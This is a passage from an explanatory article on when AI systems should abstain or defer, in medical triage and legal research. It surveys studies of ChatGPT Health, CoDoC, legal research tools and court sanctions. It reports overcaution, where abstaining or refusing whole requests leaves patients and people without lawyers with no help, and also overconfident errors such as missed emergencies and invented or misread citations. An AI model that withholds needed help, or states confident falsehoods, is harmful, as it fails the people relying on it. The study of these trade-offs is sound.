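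| 5% | 2.50 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 15.00 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

Calling the nurse is the best choice between about 0.8% and 18%. Below that range the patient can stay at home, and above it the call only delays treatment.

Near the bottom of the range, only about one caller in 120 has an emergency. Nurses who hear so many false alarms may start to miss real ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. If they missed 30% of emergencies instead of 5%, the range in which a call is the best choice would shrink to between about 1.1% and 3.8%. A service that refers people to nurses too readily can therefore make those calls less useful.

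Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how ChatGPT Health handles this trade-off. OpenAI launched the system, which advises the public on how urgently to seek care, in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 patient descriptions, varied details such as race and sex, and collected 960 responses. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each description, and half the descriptions had a single correct level.

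In 33 of 64 responses (52%) about clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital. It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to clearly non-urgent cases, mostly a routine doctor's visit and never a trip to the emergency department. This happened in 95% of responses when the description gave only symptoms and 34% when it included test results or examination findings. Most people at home have only their symptoms to report, so the 95% figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

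If ChatGPT Health had sent patients to hospital whenever it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, it would have caught all 33 emergencies it missed. It would also have sent at least 123 patients who needed only an urgent appointment, nearly four for each of those emergencies. Emergencies are probably much rarer in everyday questions than in this test. If they were ten times rarer relative to urgent cases, it would send nearly forty such patients for each additional emergency caught.

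There are other reasons to be cautious about the 52% figure. The clear emergencies came from only two scenarios, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health missed none of the textbook emergencies, such as stroke, in a separate set of 128 responses. The prompt also required it to choose one of four levels.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of the multiple-choice format. It describes an earlier experiment on an asthma emergency in which GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the right triage level in 0% to 24% of attempts when they had to reply with a letter, and in every attempt when they could write freely. Two Claude models showed no such difference. Among the small open models in the newer study, free text raised Gemma 3 4B's triage accuracy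 by 17 percentage points and lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 10. The multiple-choice format may therefore have inflated ChatGPT Health's miss rate, but we can't tell by how much from other models' results.

### Patients with no doctor to turn to

Escalation helps only if the patient can reach a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues added statements about insurance, transport or work that would make it hard for the patient to get care. These had no significant effect on ChatGPT Health's advice, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. The advice should stay the same in a true emergency, but in a borderline case, unchanged advice may send patients to an appointment they have said they can't easily make.

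A needless hospital visit might cost such a patient 5 units instead of the assumed 1, because of the bill or lost wages. Without a nurse to call, the threshold for going to hospital would then rise from 2% to about 9%. A long journey can also make waiting more dangerous, which would lower the threshold again. The model rarely has enough information to choose a threshold for the patient, so a calibrated estimate of the risk, with the warning signs that would change it, would be more useful than a fixed threshold.

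A public telephone line can fill part of the gap. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compares ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, a British health advice service. For acute angle closure glaucoma, an eye emergency, both chatbots sent the patient to hospital, while the symptom checker recommended a call with one of the service's nurses. That advice was not urgent enough, but the nurse could still have corrected it. The same advice would be of little use in a country without such a line.

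Scores on tests of medical abstention can fail to reflect what helps patients without a doctor. Handler and colleagues describe a patient who reported recurrent hand tremors and gave little other information. With an ordinary prompt, Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail and gave interim advice before recommending follow-up care. With a stricter prompt, it mentioned the causes briefly, put seeing a healthcare provider first and explained when to seek emergency care. Its score rose from 0.08 to 0.75. Someone who can't see a provider might well have learned more from the first response.

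Conditional advice can be better than abstaining. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B sometimes declined to choose one level of urgency because it lacked a fact. In one case, it recommended the emergency room if the patient's blood pressure was above 180/120, a same-day clinic if it was between 140 and 180, and a review within two weeks otherwise. A patient who can borrow a blood pressure monitor can act on that without seeing a doctor first.

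### Passing cases to a clinician

The third premise is much more secure inside a hospital, and researchers have built systems around it. Google DeepMind (2023) introduced CoDoC, which decides whether to rely on a medical imaging model or on the usual clinical process. CoDoC uses past cases that record the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis to learn whether the model or the clinician has been more reliable at each score. It doesn't require changes to the imaging model.

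On British breast-screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the standard process, in which two people read each scan and another opinion settles disagreements. It did this without missing more cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial imaging systems. But Google DeepMind describes these as "hypothetical medical settings". The clinicians' opinions came from existing records, so the study couldn't measure how clinicians would behave if CoDoC sent them cases.

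*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later extended the idea to grading liver scarring. The model was better than radiologists at diagnosing early scarring but worse at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. Combining the model with radiologists reduced the number of scans they had to assess by 74% to 92%.

When a language model abstains, it sometimes passes the case to a stronger model. In *ConfTriage* (2026), a general language model judges whether lung nodules are cancerous from written descriptions of the scans. It decided 76.5% of cases itself and passed the rest to a specialist imaging model. The combined system scored 0.882 on F1, which balances missed cancers against false alarms. *ConfTriage* still recommends that any clinical use include a way to send cases back to a human reader. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study by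 Fanconi and van der Schaar in which cascades like this, based on the same confidence signal, did not improve cost-efficiency on medical questions.

### When confidence fails for a group of patients

Deferral works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which can be true for some patients but not others. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight open models whether single brain scan images showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were. The 3,888 images came from 150 people treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 100 healthy volunteers.

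For the glioma patients, no confidence threshold kept the error rate of any of the eight models at or below 5%. With a 10% limit, Gemma 4 12B could release 24% of its answers, and no other model could release more than 2.5%. Remapping the confidence scores wouldn't improve these results. The researchers chose each threshold after seeing the right answers, so thresholds chosen in advance would probably do worse.

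Gemma's confidence mostly reflected which answer it gave, averaging 97% for "tumour" and about 91% for "no tumour", whether the answer was right or wrong. Among the glioma patients, "tumour" was right more often than "no tumour", so higher confidence tended to go with correct answers. Among the healthy volunteers, every "tumour" answer was wrong, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.82.

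A hospital that tested only on healthy people could choose a dangerous model. InternVL2.5 8B was right on 96% of the images from healthy volunteers, so it met the 5% error limit without deferring any of them, but it missed 58% of the images that showed tumours or related changes. The models tested were fairly small general models looking at one image at a time, so these figures don't apply to specialist imaging systems, but those systems also need to be tested on each patient group separately.

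*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of language models' uncertainty on written questions also depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave patients from unfamiliar contexts the same confidence scores as textbook cases. A hospital can't set a reliable threshold for a group with too few marked answers, so it may have to send all of that group's questions to clinicians.

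### How clinicians respond to a score or an abstention

Jabbour and colleagues compared what clinicians do with and without a confidence score. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and gave each nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and each condition has its own treatment.

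The clinicians judged the first three patients without AI help. For the other six, an AI system scored each possible condition from 0 to 100. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw every score. For the other half, the system hid all of its wrong scores and a few right ones, and showed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions whose scores the system would hide.

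| | Clinician alone | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores led clinicians to miss needed treatments and to give unneeded ones, which supports the objection that clinicians rely on the scores they are shown. *OmniMed-Jev* cites work by Qazi and colleagues in which biased or overconfident output lowered clinicians' accuracy even after they had been trained to use AI.

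Withholding the wrong scores eliminated the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. The clinicians may have taken a withheld score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have thought more about the conditions whose scores they could see. Jabbour and colleagues note that for respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

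The results show that a clinician's unaided accuracy is the wrong figure to use in the escalation rule, since an abstention can itself change the clinician's decision. The table leaves out the cases where the system showed clinicians a correct score, so they may still be better off with it than without it. When the system withheld a score, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than when working alone, compared with 13 points for the others. These groups also differed in age and profession, so experience may not explain the gap, but training clinicians to treat a withheld score as an open question seems worth trying.

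### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the main document on software that advises clinicians is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which concerns a 2016 law that excludes some of this software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA issued the current version on January 29, 2026. The law firm Covington analyzed the version issued earlier that month in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). According to its analysis, the FDA will now use its discretion not to enforce device rules against tools that give a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. A single recommendation gives a clinician no alternatives to weigh, so information about how likely it is to be right matters more.

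According to CITI Program, a training organisation, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the results of clinical validation and the known limitations. The software's output should also flag missing or unusual inputs. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally doesn't qualify for the exclusion, because clinicians have too little time to review the basis for its advice. These recommendations would help a hospital spot a tool tested on the wrong patients, but a developer could follow them without reporting how often answers given at 90% confidence are correct.

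Emergo by UL, a consultancy, expects the FDA's separate guidance on medical devices that use AI to lead manufacturers to display confidence levels and require users to check the output when confidence falls below a threshold. The FDA has put the final version on the second of its two lists of planned guidance. *OmniMed-Jev* also cites the European Union, the US standards agency NIST and the patient-safety organisation ECRI as expecting descriptions of calibrated uncertainty and deferral for individual cases. Displaying confidence levels could still do harm if they are wrong, and a rule that requires checks only below a threshold would let confident errors through unchecked.

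## Abstention in law

A legal answer usually states what the law is and cites an authority for it, such as a statute or an earlier court decision. Citing a wrong authority can lose a case or get a lawyer punished, while an abstention usually just sends the lawyer back to ordinary research. Law therefore seems well suited to abstention, though how much abstaining helps depends on the type of error.

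### Invented, misread and misplaced authority

The best-known error is the invented case, in which a model gives a plausible name, volume and page number for a decision that no court made. Checking the citations is usually better than having the model abstain, because a look-up takes a minute and the lawyer keeps the genuine citations that a more cautious model would have left out.

Look-ups can miss genuine cases, though. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, extracted 27,949 case citations from real briefs and could not find about a tenth of them (2,854) in the free database CourtListener. Most of the missing ones were in the formats of Westlaw and Lexis, the two big commercial services. In a brief with 50 genuine citations and one invented one, a free look-up would therefore flag about six, most of them genuine. Only someone with a subscription to a commercial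 service can quickly sort them out.

A real case cited for a claim it doesn't support is harder to catch than an invented case, because the link works. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) gives many examples from commercial research tools. Westlaw's tool reported that a California court had found a ban on running a grocery store potentially unenforceable, when the court had reversed that finding. Lexis+ AI, advertised as giving "hallucination-free" linked citations, cited a real decision when asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten.

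A tool can also state law that is out of date or from the wrong jurisdiction. Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The decision it cited was still good law, but that decision described an older one that was not. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so the reader had no citation to check.

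Finding such errors requires reading the decision and tracing how later courts treated it. That takes far longer than looking up a citation, so a score that flagged doubtful citations would be most valuable here. Models' citations of case law also seem to need more suspicion than their citations of legislation. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the models' mentions of precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of their mentions of laws.

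### Early tests of models and research tools

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four general models on cases sampled from all three levels of the US federal courts. The questions ranged from who wrote the majority opinion to whether one case agreed with another. On questions with a known answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time.

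Expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.06 for PaLM 2, 0.10 for GPT-3.5, 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.42 for Llama 2. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was third best calibrated. Accuracy and calibration were both worse for lower courts, so a confidence threshold set on Supreme Court cases would let through too many errors about the local courts where most people's cases start.

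Some questions had no answer key, so the researchers asked each one twice and counted contradictory answers, which can't both be right. When asked for a case's central holding (the legal rule it stands for), the models contradicted themselves at least 63% of the time. A system that withheld contradictory answers would have answered at most 37% of these questions, including some that the models got wrong both times.

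Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools that search legal documents before answering, and marked the responses by hand. They marked a response as accurate if it was correct and cited valid authority, hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims, and incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct answer without citations. Counting incomplete responses as abstentions gives approximate figures for coverage and selective accuracy.

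| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 82% | 79% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 75% | 56% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 37% | 54% |

Ask Practical Law AI tied for the lowest share of hallucinated responses but had the lowest selective accuracy, although the difference from Westlaw's tool on that second measure could easily be due to chance. It made few errors mainly because it gave few complete answers. It searches only articles by its publisher's lawyers, whereas the other two tools search cases and statutes.

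Westlaw's tool scores higher than Ask Practical Law AI when the error penalty is below about 1.4, and lower when the penalty is above that. Lexis+ AI scores higher than both, but at a penalty above 3.8 it would score below a tool that declined every question.

### What has changed by 2026

These tests used older models. Newer models do much better when they can search, but they still often fail to notice when the right authority is missing.

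*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026 on 413 research questions written by practicing attorneys. The models could search the web and case law. A response passed only if it met every criterion for a correct answer and its sources checked out. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 42.9% of the time with search tools and 8.7% without them.

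The model also earned 85% of the available partial credit, which means many of its failed answers were mostly right. Such answers are risky because a reader may not notice the missing exception or controlling case. The benchmark doesn't show whether the model's confidence would have helped identify them, because it measures only whether the final answer is correct and counts an abstention as a failure.

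In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested abstention directly with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to pick that case's holding from five options. Demir added a "none of these" option and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. He compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. Jev and d1-ultra are decision models. The last two columns are calculated from his results.

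| | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78% | 76% |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 75% | 73% |
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% | 60% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 92% | 55% |

When the right holding was missing, Jev abstained more often than any other model. But Gemini answered more questions than Jev and got a larger share of its answers right. When the right holding was present, Jev still abstained on many passages, and it chose a wrong holding somewhat more often than Gemini did.

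Combining two models worked better. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when another decision model, pplx-decider, chose the same option, and sent the other passages to a person. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%, but barely changed the share of passages handled correctly. Needless reviews, where the right holding was available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The change is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a needless review, which must be true for almost any lawyer.

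Simply telling a model to abstain is much less effective. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), an instruction to abstain cut Qwen3 14B's misleading answers from 89.8% to 69.9%, while the model abstained on 30.1% of questions. Both figures appear to be shares of all questions. If so, the model answered none correctly and should have abstained every time. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested models on statutes with part of the necessary text missing. GPT-4o recognised the gap 72% of the time and HyperClovaX 14B only 43%.

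Liu and colleagues, as cited by Demir, found that the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

### The record in the courts

The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps the main public record of these errors in court, a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Willison (2025) reported 116 cases in May 2025. Charlotin had counted 1,352 by April 2026, and Demir reports 2,203 as of October 19, 2026. A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases later that October.

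These counts include only errors that someone caught. Courts and opposing lawyers now look for them, which probably explains part of the growth. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. Errors that are easy to prove are also more likely to be counted. Even so, 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. A tool that only checked whether cases exist would have missed those errors.

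Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland attorney who cited four nonexistent cases in a federal lawsuit against the city. When the court asked for copies, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing, she offered three other cases, then acknowledged that she had used AI and couldn't find the original four. The court found that she had also misrepresented seven real cases, and in October 2025 it ordered her to pay $7,500 within 30 days.

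On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely. That decision also rested on her neglect of other clients, so it doesn't show the usual punishment for false citations alone. Penalties can exceed $7,500. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction for an attorney's false AI citations, then ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

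### What lawyers' duties require

Most US states have adopted a version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.1 requires competence, including "thoroughness and preparation", and Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise the non-lawyers who assist them. Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court and requires the lawyer to correct a material one already made. A lawyer who unknowingly cites an invented case in a filing may not have broken the candour rule at that point, but has probably broken the competence rule, and must correct the filing once they learn the case is invented.

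Newer rules explicitly require checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a state court rule requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Demir lists similar proposals in California and Texas. California's proposal would amend the candour rule, but the state had not adopted the change by October 2026.

All these duties fall on the lawyer, whatever the tool's confidence. Suppose a brief cites 20 authorities, each with a calibrated 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For the lawyer to be 95% sure that every citation is right, each would need about a 99.7% chance of being right. None of the legal tools tested comes close to that, so the lawyer still has to read everything cited.

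Magesh and colleagues point out that this much checking can cancel the time saved by using AI. The professional reason for a model to abstain is therefore mainly to save lawyers work. When a model abstains, the lawyer knows the research still has to be done, but when it gives a false lead, the lawyer has to find, read and reject that lead first. Confidence scores can also help lawyers decide which authorities to read most closely, as long as they read the others too.

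### Confidence when the law is unsettled

Measuring calibration requires knowing which answers are correct, but some legal questions have no agreed answer. Two federal appeals courts may read the same statute in opposite ways, or no court may have considered the point. Legal philosophers disagree about whether such questions have right answers, but a tester cannot use either position to decide which answer to mark correct. Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, while H. L. A. Hart held that existing law sometimes does not settle a case and judges have to make new law.

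One solution is to treat the model's confidence score as a prediction of how a court would rule. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the law in 1897 as prophecies of what courts will do. A score of 70% would then mean a 70% chance that a court would rule as the model answered, and a tester could apply the Brier score once courts had ruled.

A prediction of how a court will rule has to specify the court and the date, because the same argument might have a 90% chance in California and 10% in Texas. The chance may also depend on which judges hear the case. If 60% of an appeals court's judges favour one reading, and three judges drawn at random vote independently, that reading wins about 65% of the time. Testing these predictions is slow, and many disputes settle before a court rules. Those that reach a ruling may be unusually close, so a model that is well calibrated on them might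 not be well calibrated on the rest.

A low chance of winning is no reason for the model to abstain. If a claim is worth $100,000 and pursuing it costs $30,000, a client who cares only about the average result should go ahead whenever the chance of winning is above 30%. A model that gave no forecast when the chance was below 75% would withhold forecasts near 30%, which the client needs most. The Model Rules also let lawyers argue in good faith for changing the law, so an argument with a 20% chance can be proper if the authorities it cites are real.

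A useful reply needs one score for the chance that the cited authorities say what the reply claims, and another for the chance that a particular court would agree. The model should present the authorities as support only if the first score is very high, but the second can be low as long as it is accurate.

A model's claim that courts disagree can be wrong. Lexis+ AI wrote that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had not definitively settled the standard for a type of employment claim. It cited a recent decision by that court alongside older rulings from lower courts, but the recent decision controlled. A model should therefore have good evidence before it calls a question unsettled, just as it should before it states a rule.

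Current models handle conflicting authorities poorly. On *Legal Research Bench*, the models passed 20.4% of the questions that required reconciling several authorities, compared with 29.9% of the rest. All of those questions had answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on, but attorneys who marked a sample of responses agreed on whether a response passed only about 88% of the time. They would probably agree less on open questions, which limits how precisely a model's calibration could be measured with lawyers' opinions as the answer key.

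### People without a lawyer

The strongest objection to abstaining on legal questions is that people who can't afford a lawyer, like patients without a doctor, may get no help when the system declines to answer. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted on Willison's weblog in October 2025, found that people representing themselves account for most US cases involving AI hallucinations in court filings. She attributes their reliance on free or cheap AI tools to the cost of legal representation.

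Laypeople face a higher risk of error. Dahl and colleagues note that language models did worst on complex questions and questions about lower courts, and often accepted false premises. For example, when asked what year a case was overruled, models often gave a year even though the case had never been overruled. A layperson is more likely than a lawyer to ask such a question, and less likely to notice that the answer is wrong.

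Being without a lawyer therefore increases the harm from both abstentions and errors. More harm from abstentions lowers the confidence a model should need before answering, while more harm from errors raises it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 5. For a lawyer, an abstention means some extra research and might lose 0.1 points, so the threshold for answering is 4.9/6, or 82%. For a tenant who may miss a court deadline without an answer, an abstention might lose a full point, which lowers the threshold to 67%. But if the tenant can't detect a wrong answer and would lose 20 points from it, the threshold rises to 90%.

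The objection holds against a system that refuses whole requests, but it is much weaker against one that withholds only the doubtful parts. A tenant facing eviction first needs to know which form to file, by what date, and where to find free help, and a model can often take these from the court's website. US courts generally read filings by people without lawyers leniently, and many of the forms don't ask for case citations. Omitting a doubtful precedent would therefore do the tenant little harm, but they could lose their home if the model also left out the deadline.
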